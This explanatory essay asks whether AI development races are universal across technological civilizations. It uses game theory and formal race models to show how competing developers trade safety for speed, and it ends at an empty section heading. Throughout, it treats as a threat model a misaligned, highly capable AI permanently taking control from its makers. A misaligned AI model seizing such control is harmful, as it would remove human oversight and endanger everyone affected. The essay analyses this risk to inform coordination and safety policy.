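# Would every technological civilization race to build unsafe AI? Competition, coordination failure and the possible exceptions

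## The claim that AI races are universal, and the ideas it rests on

An AI race is a contest among developers of powerful artificial intelligence in which each gains by being ahead and can go faster by accepting more risk. The risk that worries people most is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A misaligned system much more capable than its makers might permanently take control away from them. Every developer may therefore prefer that all of them slow down, and yet none slows down. Most discussion of this problem concerns the United States and China, or a handful of companies. But the reasoning requires only parties, choices and payoffs, none of which is unique to humans. The same pressure might therefore arise in every technological civilization, meaning any society, of whatever species or origin, that can build machines that match or exceed its members'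 intelligence.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend), guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Soares thinks most of the others solve alignment because it is "hard but not that hard", and because a fair number of species would be smarter than humans, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated by the time they reached our level of technology. Soares also remarks in passing that a species with a hive mind would probably find alignment easier, since it would not need to rush.

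Soares calls the figure a wild guess, admits to having little argument for it beyond a general sense of the problem, and warns that a few more minutes' thought might change it. Soares would be inclined to go lower, except that the one evolved species we have observed seems bent on destroying itself. The remark about hive minds is more useful than the figure because it contains a hypothesis about why civilizations fail. If they fail at alignment mainly because they hurry, and hurry because they contain rivals, then the failure rate depends on how common such rivalry is. But if alignment is simply very hard, a hive mind may fail even without hurrying.

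### Two games that are easy to confuse

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party can do better by changing only its own. The parties can settle into an equilibrium that they all like less than another outcome they could have reached by acting together, which is called a coordination failure. *Game Theory*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, uses this possibility to explain how an AI race might continue even if everyone in it agreed that it could end in catastrophe.

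The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

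In the AI version of the game, two developers replace the prisoners, racing replaces confessing, and holding back replaces staying silent. The table uses the payoffs from Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with 3 added to each to avoid negative numbers. This doesn't change the game, because only the order of the payoffs matters. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's.

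| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 for holding back and 3 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so game theorists call racing a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back. Neither can get a better result by changing its own choice alone.

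Two features of this argument make it tempting to apply it to civilizations on other planets. First, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. It doesn't need to understand how the other player thinks, which makes the argument easier to extend to alien minds. Second, the payoffs need not be selfish. They can measure success at any goal, so even two altruistic groups could fall into the trap if they disagreed about what the future should contain.

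The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can slip away and catch a hare alone. Stag is better than hare, and a hunter who waits for the stag after the other has left gets nothing. Clifton's payoffs for this game, again with developers for hunters, are these:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
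|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in that the 2s and 3s have been swapped. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, but if B races, A still does best by racing. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both parties prefer mutual restraint. Clifton distinguishes two motives that can spoil cooperation. Greed is the motive to gain by racing while the other party holds back, and fear is the motive to avoid the loss from holding back while the other party races. Both motives are present in a prisoner's dilemma, but only fear is present in a stag hunt.

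What a civilization could do about its race depends on which game the race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would break a promise to cooperate even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so somebody has to punish the breach. In a stag hunt, each party would keep the promise if it were confident that the other would, so the parties need a way to see what the other is doing. Brian Skyrms, whose book *The Stag Hunt* did much to revive interest in the game, describes it as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and as a question of trust.

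Trust may still fail, and it becomes harder to sustain as the number of parties grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions in which one defector is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone, as a single polluter might spoil a lake. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

### Which game is the AI race?

People who say that the race is unstoppable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that this is often a mistake, and the argument is short enough to work through. Let *W* be the value of winning with an aligned AI, and suppose that losing to a rival's aligned AI is as bad as winning is good. Let *D* be the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and *q* the probability that it does. If nobody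 builds, nothing happens, and everyone's payoff is 0. A party that builds while its rival refrains can expect

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

This is greater than 0, so that building alone is tempting, only when *q* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each party prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

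Two sides may still race when *q* is above the threshold. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and neither side knows what the other will do, so each treats its rival as equally likely to build or hold back. Each side then does better by building as long as *q* is below about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, both would therefore race, even though restraint is an equilibrium they both prefer.

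The numbers in the formula are also open to dispute. One reader of the essay objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe if the winner gets to direct the resources of the whole reachable universe, which would push the threshold to 50% or above. The same reader pointed out that an individual leader may see fast progress in AI as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. A species that did not age would lack that motive. The parties also act on their own estimates of *q*, so a civilization whose developers all underestimated the danger would behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true odds.

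A third idea, the tragedy of the commons, extends the reasoning from two parties to many. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using an example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Herdsmen share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin sets at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of −1 from the overgrazing, because everyone shares the damage. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding more animals, and they do so until the pasture is ruined. AI development is similar in that the developer collects most of the reward for speed, while the danger falls on everyone.

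The analogy with an overgrazed commons is imperfect in a way that favours restraint. The harm from overgrazing is shared among the herdsmen, so the more of them there are, the less each one suffers from the harm he causes. But a developer whose AI kills everyone loses everything it has, however many others die too. It ignores the loss to the others, which may be enormous, but its own loss should still give it a reason for restraint. The analogy fits better where the harm is partial, or where the developer does not believe the harm will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a commons on which nobody grazes anything is hardly ideal, and likewise a civilization that never built powerful AI might forgo a great deal. The aim of restraint may therefore be to keep AI capability from growing faster than safety improves, which is harder to agree on than a ban.

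### The argument in five premises

With these ideas in hand, the case for a universal race can be set out as follows.

1. A civilization can build powerful AI before it can make that AI safe.
2. Several independent parties are able to build it.
3. Being first pays.
4. Speed costs safety.
5. No binding agreement is available in time.

The conclusion is that the parties will build faster and less safely than they would all choose if they could decide together. Any of the five premises could fail, and someone who rejects the conclusion has to find one that does.

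If AI became safe before it became powerful, or at the same time, there might still be a race, but it would be towards something good, and the losers would only be disappointed. If only one party could build AI, it might be careless or unlucky, but nobody would be hurrying it. Soares's hive mind is an exception for this reason, and a world government might be one too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two forceful advocates of the claim that being first brings a large advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash thinks this is where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build a bomb and not use it, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. With a superintelligent AI, according to Ash, building it and using it are the same act, and a rival that has refrained from building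 one cannot retaliate. If that is right, whoever comes second has no later chance to respond, which removes one of the ordinary supports of cooperation, the prospect of dealing with the same people again.

It is plausible that developers can build AI faster by giving up some safety, since testing takes time and they can skip some of it. But this depends on the technology. It would be false if the safest way to build AI were also the quickest, or if a recklessly built system could never be made to work. How much safety rivals will give up for how much speed is a question for formal models of the race.

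Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful because he thought breaking out of one would be too easy and too rewarding. The essay that quotes him replies that the parties in a stag hunt do not want to break out, so a treaty needs verification and assurance more than force. Both may be right for different values of *q*. Hardin would have agreed with the pessimists only in part. He began with the nuclear arms race as an example of a problem with "no technical solution", but went on to propose laws and taxes, which do not depend on anyone's goodwill but do require an authority that can impose them. The words "in time" also matter, because a civilization might be able to create such an authority in fifty years but have only ten.

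The five premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because they leave open how much a party gains by being first and how much danger haste adds. If the gain is modest and the danger is great, all five can be true while restraint remains an equilibrium, because nobody would want to race against a rival that was visibly holding back. To show that racing is the only equilibrium, one must also show that the parties believe the gain from being first outweighs the added danger. Without that, the premises establish only that a race can happen and can sustain itself once it has begun.

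### Two senses of "universal"

"Universal" can mean two things here. Under strict universality, every technological civilization faces the race. Under conditional universality, any civilization that meets stated conditions faces it, whatever its biology. Those conditions would be the five premises and the requirement about amounts just described.

The strict and conditional claims need different evidence. A single civilization without internal rivals would refute the strict claim but not the conditional one. Refuting the conditional claim would take a civilization that met every condition and still had no race. Much of the conditional claim's plausibility comes from game theory, which is mathematics and therefore holds in other galaxies too. Game theory does not support the strict claim, because a theorem about players with certain payoffs cannot establish that such players exist, or how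 many there are. The strict claim also requires that every technological civilization has several builders, a prize for the first to succeed, and no way to hold them to an agreement. Evidence for that has to come from biology, politics and the nature of the technology.

Writers who make sweeping claims in this area do not always observe the difference. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, the astronomer Michael Garrett asks whether artificial superintelligence might be a bottleneck for *all* civilizations. Soares, by contrast, expects many species to coordinate better than we do. A civilization may also race and survive by luck, or die from a blunder without racing, so Soares's figure of a third is not an estimate of how many civilizations race.

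### Why anyone asks

The question matters in practice because the answer affects how much would be lost if humanity failed. If other civilizations tend to do better, they may make good use of part of the universe that we might have used well ourselves, but if they tend to fail as we do, and for the same reasons, no one will make up for the loss. *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) divides the problem into two hypotheses. The first is that other space-faring civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources humanity might have claimed. The second, which Riché calls the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, is that humanity's space-faring civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as theirs would. If both are true, whether humanity spreads into space matters less than what it would do there, and people who care impartially about the far future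 should worry less about extinction as such and more about alignment.

On the first hypothesis, Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess of 84% and a conservative estimate of 64%. Both figures assume some form of evidential decision theory, in which one's choice counts as evidence about what one's exact copies elsewhere will choose, so a reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept either. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who instead thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

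Races enter the argument through the similarity hypothesis. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché argues that the agents who shape a space-faring civilization are the winners of a long series of nearly winner-takes-all contests. The series runs from competing biochemistries through planets, species, regions, states and companies to the individuals with the most influence over the first superintelligent AIs. Riché concludes that because every civilization must pass through a similar series, the winners should resemble one another more than people usually suppose.

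Only the later contests, among states, companies and individuals, are races in the sense that matters for AI safety, because their competitors can choose to take risks in order to go faster. The earlier contests, which make up most of the list, involved no such choice. Carbon-based life, for example, did not outpace silicon-based life by risking its own safety. The evidence about the later contests comes almost entirely from the history of the Earth. Anyone who infers from that history that other civilizations contain rival states and technology companies is assuming much of what an argument for strict universality needs to prove.

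Riché's argument also partly supports and partly undercuts the claim that AI races are universal. Riché argues that game theory constrains the stable norms of any intelligent species, but the norms derived from it are reciprocity, fairness and the punishment of free riders. Riché also suggests that the hazards young civilizations face would tend to eliminate the ones that cooperate badly. If so, the civilizations that reach advanced technology may have had a good deal of practice at getting out of prisoner's dilemmas. Riché acknowledges that the post makes the case for similarity without reviewing the case against it.

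## Why rivals trade safety for speed

The five premises don't specify how much a competitor gains from being first or how much danger haste adds. Formal models of AI races represent these two amounts with symbols or numbers and derive what rational competitors would do. Three such models support the claim that rivals will trade safety for speed, but each depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook in its main result.

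### Skill, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins and builds its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish.

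A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Since a team can gain at most one point in the race by dropping all its precautions, *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is close to 0, winning depends almost entirely on recklessness, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

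How careful the teams are depends on what they know. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, as against losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which is *es*, so the cut gains the team *εes*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. That costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

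*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions.

If two teams have enmity 1 and *µ* = 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. Because both have cut safety by the same amount, each still has a one in two chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. This is a coordination failure like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, except that it can be more or less severe.

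Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium, a team with capability *c* chooses

*s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The weakest teams take the greatest risks. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers for having made its own AI more dangerous, and a small cut in safety improves its poor chances by a large proportion.

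If every team's capability is public, only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the second best matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, for a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

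The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to five cases. The last three columns give the risk of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

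More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each extra team lowers every team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by being reckless. When every team's skill is public, each extra team makes the top two more likely to be close in skill. But under private information, extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters enough, as the last two rows show. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

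Lower enmity always reduces the danger but doesn't always remove it. Under private information, the formula for two teams with *µ* = 1.5 still gives a risk of about 15% as enmity approaches zero. If a weak team took full precautions, it would lose some races it could have won to rivals even weaker and less careful. So teams that can't see one another's capabilities or agree on a standard may still cut corners, even if they hardly mind who wins.

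The result about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams are at least as careful when they know nothing as when they have any information, and when enmity is at its maximum, public information is the most dangerous condition. Under private information, a careless team can win only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows, whereas under public information the top two teams only have to be close to each other. At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private information, as in the third row of the table.

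This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a lead raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If luck matters enough, cutting corners adds very little to that chance, and both sides take full precautions. In one example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private only when a lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning. Below that, rivals are safer knowing how far apart they are, since many will find the gap too large for a desperate race to be worthwhile.

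The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their missile force, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have raced less if the Soviet Union had actually been ahead and had proved it.

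Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety counts, since a losing state may run dangerous tests too. If both states' safety counts equally and enmity is at its maximum, the equilibrium safety level under no information falls by half (unless it was at its upper limit). This happens because each state now controls only part of the risk and leaves the rest to its rival.

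A developer that warns others about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has one. In the model presented in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), such a warning sometimes leads a rival to make its next investment sooner. The most advanced laboratories in the model, which lose the most when rivals pursue them, stay quiet more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the sender's only motive is to prevent the accident.

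Nothing in this model is specific to humans. The teams could be companies, clans or colonies of some other species. Enmity requires only that a team prefer its own success to a rival's. The model does assume that precautions cost speed, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that each team responds sensibly to what it expects of the others. A species' biology and technology would affect the values of *n*, *e* and *µ*, which the model leaves open. The race does not guarantee a dangerous outcome, since two moderately hostile teams in a contest of skill take full precautions when neither knows its own strength.

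### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

One might expect that a bad enough catastrophe would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, at least in the last stage of a race. Two parties are each able to deploy a powerful AI, and whoever does so first becomes the leader and the other the follower. As before, *W* is the value of winning, *D* the loss in a catastrophe and *q* the probability of one. Let *K* be the leader's cost of building the AI, and *f* the fraction of the prize that goes to the follower if all goes well. The leader can expect

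(1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* − *K*,

and the follower can expect

*f*(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

The follower's payoff includes the loss *qD* even though the follower deployed nothing, because the catastrophe reaches everyone. A party would rather lead than follow if the first expression is greater than the second. Since −*qD* appears in both, it cancels, leaving

(1 − 2*f*)(1 − *q*)*W* > *K*.

The catastrophe still affects this decision through its probability, since a higher *q* makes the prize less likely. But its size, *D*, has disappeared.

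Suppose that *W* is 200, *K* is 10, *q* is 50%, and the follower gets nothing.

| | If *D* = 1,000 | If *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expects | −410 | −4,910 |
| Follower expects | −500 | −5,000 |
| Advantage of leading | 90 | 90 |

Both parties expect to lose heavily, and both would be far better off if nobody deployed. Yet leading is better than following by 90, no matter how bad the catastrophe is. With *D* at 1,000, a party prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 20, but deploying is better than a world with no deployment only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A larger *D* widens this range by raising its upper limit. Both parties would then regret more of the races they would run anyway, although they would not race any harder.

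Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy refrains too, so *D* appears only in the payoff for attacking. The more destructive a war would be, the stronger the country's reason to wait. Waiting doesn't protect Tan's follower, which suffers the same catastrophe either way.

That comparison makes the strong assumption that if one party waits, the other will certainly deploy, and with the same probability of disaster. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the rival will also hold back, leaving both with 0. Waiting then carries only 90% of the expected loss from disaster that deploying does, so the two losses no longer cancel out. With the figures above and *D* at 1,000, deploying is still better by 40, but with *D* at 10,000, waiting is better by 410. A small chance of mutual restraint therefore makes the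 size of the catastrophe matter again, and the bigger the catastrophe, the smaller the chance needed to make waiting the better choice.

Tan says explicitly that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In models that begin earlier, when the parties can still choose whether to race, restraint can be an equilibrium. The cancellation is therefore better evidence that races are hard to stop than that they must begin. It also explains why Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little good by itself. The disaster might persuade everyone that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* cancels however large it is. To help, the disaster would have to change something else, such as the law or the parties' expectations of each other.

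The parties may also disagree about who is more careful, which prevents the cancellation too. If each thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of catastrophe and its rival's has a 60% chance, then leading seems to reduce the danger by ten percentage points. This adds 100 to the advantage of leading when *D* is 1,000, and 1,000 when *D* is 10,000. Tan calls this addition the saviour premium. It gives the people most afraid of a catastrophe the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. By the same arithmetic, a party that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to stand aside that also grows with *D*.

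How the prize is divided also matters. If the follower were sure of half, being first would bring only the cost *K*, so neither party would hurry. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the winnings, along with financial penalties that fall only on a party that deploys an unsafe AI. These penalties do not cancel out, because the follower does not pay them.

The cancellation depends even less on psychology than the race between teams does. It does not require enmity, and Tan notes that it holds however patient or impatient the parties are. It would apply to any two parties if they faced the same catastrophe, could not share the prize evenly, and each was certain that the other would act. The first two conditions may follow from the technology, but certainty about a rival's intentions depends on the parties' history and on what they can see of each other.

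### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Tan's parties decide only whether to deploy AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how fast they would develop it and separates their reasons for hurrying. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three AI companies, or labs, pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

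Danger in this model is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. The hazard rises with the AI's capability and with the speed at which capability grows, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. Slower development means that more is known about safety when each level of capability arrives, but also that the world spends longer at each level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in total hazard, added up over the whole period, from one more month of delay. When labs spend half their computing power on capability research, the value of a month is 8.25%, a reduction of 0.0825 in total hazard.

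A lab will accept a month's delay only if its own share of the safety benefit outweighs what it loses by waiting.

- **Discounting.** Labs prefer earlier rewards. Gan assumes a rate of 3% a year, so arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25%.
- **The contest.** A lab that arrives a month before its rivals has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. At the point where all three are level, this is worth another 2.5%.
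- **The shared hazard.** A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. Each lab takes account of the danger to itself but ignores the danger its research creates for the other two, so it counts only a third of the harm.

A month's head start is thus worth 2.75% to a lab. Because the lab counts only a third of the benefit of delay, it will not wait unless the full benefit is at least three times as large, which is 8.25%. In symbols, with *n* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a fraction *p* of what is at stake, and a contest in which the advantage of a month's lead has strength *k*, the threshold is

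*nr* + *k*(*n* − 1)*p*.

With Gan's figures, discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the threshold, the shared hazard adds 0.5 and the contest adds 7.5. If a common rule set the same research share for all three labs, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying and whoever set the rule would count the danger to all of them.

In the second of the table's four cases, each lab still competes for the prize but counts all the danger its own research adds. The takeoff time for this case comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

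| | Threshold, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but all danger counted | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard, but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly bans capability research, but takeoff still ends within six years because computing power in the model doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than its total at the start.

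Abolishing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but it closes only the last 39% if the labs have already learned to count all the danger. The order matters because the contest and the labs' neglect of harm multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight, relative to the harm, to every advantage of speed, including its chance of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

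#### What Gan assumes

The model's inputs include the 18 months, the 75% risk and the assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan took the first two, and the number of labs, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where a group of AI forecasters offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also used that example's estimate that strict regulation would reduce the risk to 40% to work out how fast safety research makes AI safer. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would behave as assumed. The calibration therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, and how slow the labs would be without it, but it cannot show that real labs will race this fast.

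A race can be this dangerous even if the prize does not automatically go to whoever finishes first. In such a race, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have only a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes spending half of computing power on capability research an equilibrium. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so getting through it quickly avoids more exposure. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would therefore do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. This is a serious limit, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the same period range from 9 to 18 months. However, if the contest keeps its original strength and takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, the labs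 still race, spending 95% of their computing power on capability research, the most the model allows.

The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Delay then adds so little safety that discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push the labs past 50%, even without a contest. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that does not. Even at a risk of 25%, the contest matters less, accounting for 44% of the gap when averaged over both orders. So the claim that the prize is the main cause of the hurry holds only if the danger is very high. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong the exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

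#### More labs, one careful lab, and no secrets

Adding labs raises the threshold, because each lab counts a smaller share of the harm and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures assume that the total danger at any given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

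*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from a different model, in which the industry's total resources are fixed, and also finds that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms in this model, they race even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value for them.

One lab's restraint helps, but not much. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% because they have one fewer serious rival for the prize. This contradicts the familiar warning that if one side slows down, the others will speed up, although they might if the prize were smaller. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not last,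 because when all three labs are at that pace, each would gain by breaking the rule.

Requiring labs to work on safety is a poor substitute for limiting their speed. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs would use all the rest for capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If the labs also followed a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary accord on safety audits, which six American companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

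The most surprising result is that full openness would end the race. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, the labs would share a single frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so each would weigh all of the added danger against all of the time saved. The labs would therefore slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if no such rule existed.

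This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable a rival is without gaining any of its capability, so they know exactly how reckless they need to be. Gan's labs receive the capability itself, which leaves no lead to overtake. Gan's result is fragile, however. Any delay in publication gives the lab that made the discovery a head start until the work is released, and any secret research gives labs a private reason to hurry again. Rivals abroad could also use what the labs published without publishing anything in return.

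Gan's figures describe one industry on one planet, but the formula assumes only several developers, a common danger, a preference for earlier rewards and a prize that favours the early, so it can be tried with other values. If a species did not discount the future at all, the threshold for three labs would fall from 8.25% to 7.5%, so patience alone would barely slow its race. If only one developer existed, there would be no contest and no one else's losses would be ignored, so the threshold would fall to the discount rate, as it does under the common rule.

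## When the same reasoning predicts restraint

Tan's parties race because each is certain that the other will deploy AI regardless of its own choice. If holding back can influence the rival, or at least reduce the danger, the same self-interest may favour restraint. Game theory predicts a race only for some payoffs, so it cannot show by itself that every technological civilization faces one.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) illustrates this with a small game. Each of two parties can press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Pressing is worth 1 to the party that presses, and each process does expected damage *d* to each party. The outcome depends on how the damage from two processes combines.

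If the damage adds up, pressing always gains a party 1 and does it *d* of damage, so it presses when *d* is below 1. When both press, each ends up with 1 − 2*d*, which is worse than if neither had pressed when *d* is above 0.5. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is between 0.5 and 1. When *d* is above 1, pressing leaves a party worse off, so neither presses, even without an agreement.

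Suppose instead that AI of this kind either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Each likes candles but would never light one if they lived alone. But once one tenant has lit some, the other is no safer for not lighting any.

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between these extremes. The table adds a case in which the second process does half as much damage as the first and gives the values of *d* that lead to each result.

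| Result | Damage adds up | Second process adds half | Second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both press and both gain | below 0.5 | below 0.67 | below 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | never |
| Stag hunt | never | 1 to 2 | above 1 |
| Neither presses | above 1 | above 2 | never |

If the second process adds any damage, restraint is the only equilibrium once *d* is large enough. If it adds none, mutual pressing remains an equilibrium however large *d* is, for the same reason that the size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model.

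Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium of the flammable house, since leaving the candles unlit seems the natural default. He suggests that habit might lead the tenants there. They have always burned tiny candles, and when only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them. Developers used to competing over fairly harmless AI might likewise keep competing when it becomes dangerous. A civilization whose AI became dangerous abruptly, before anyone had formed the habit of racing, might settle on restraint even if the payoffs were the same.

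### Keeping pace with safety

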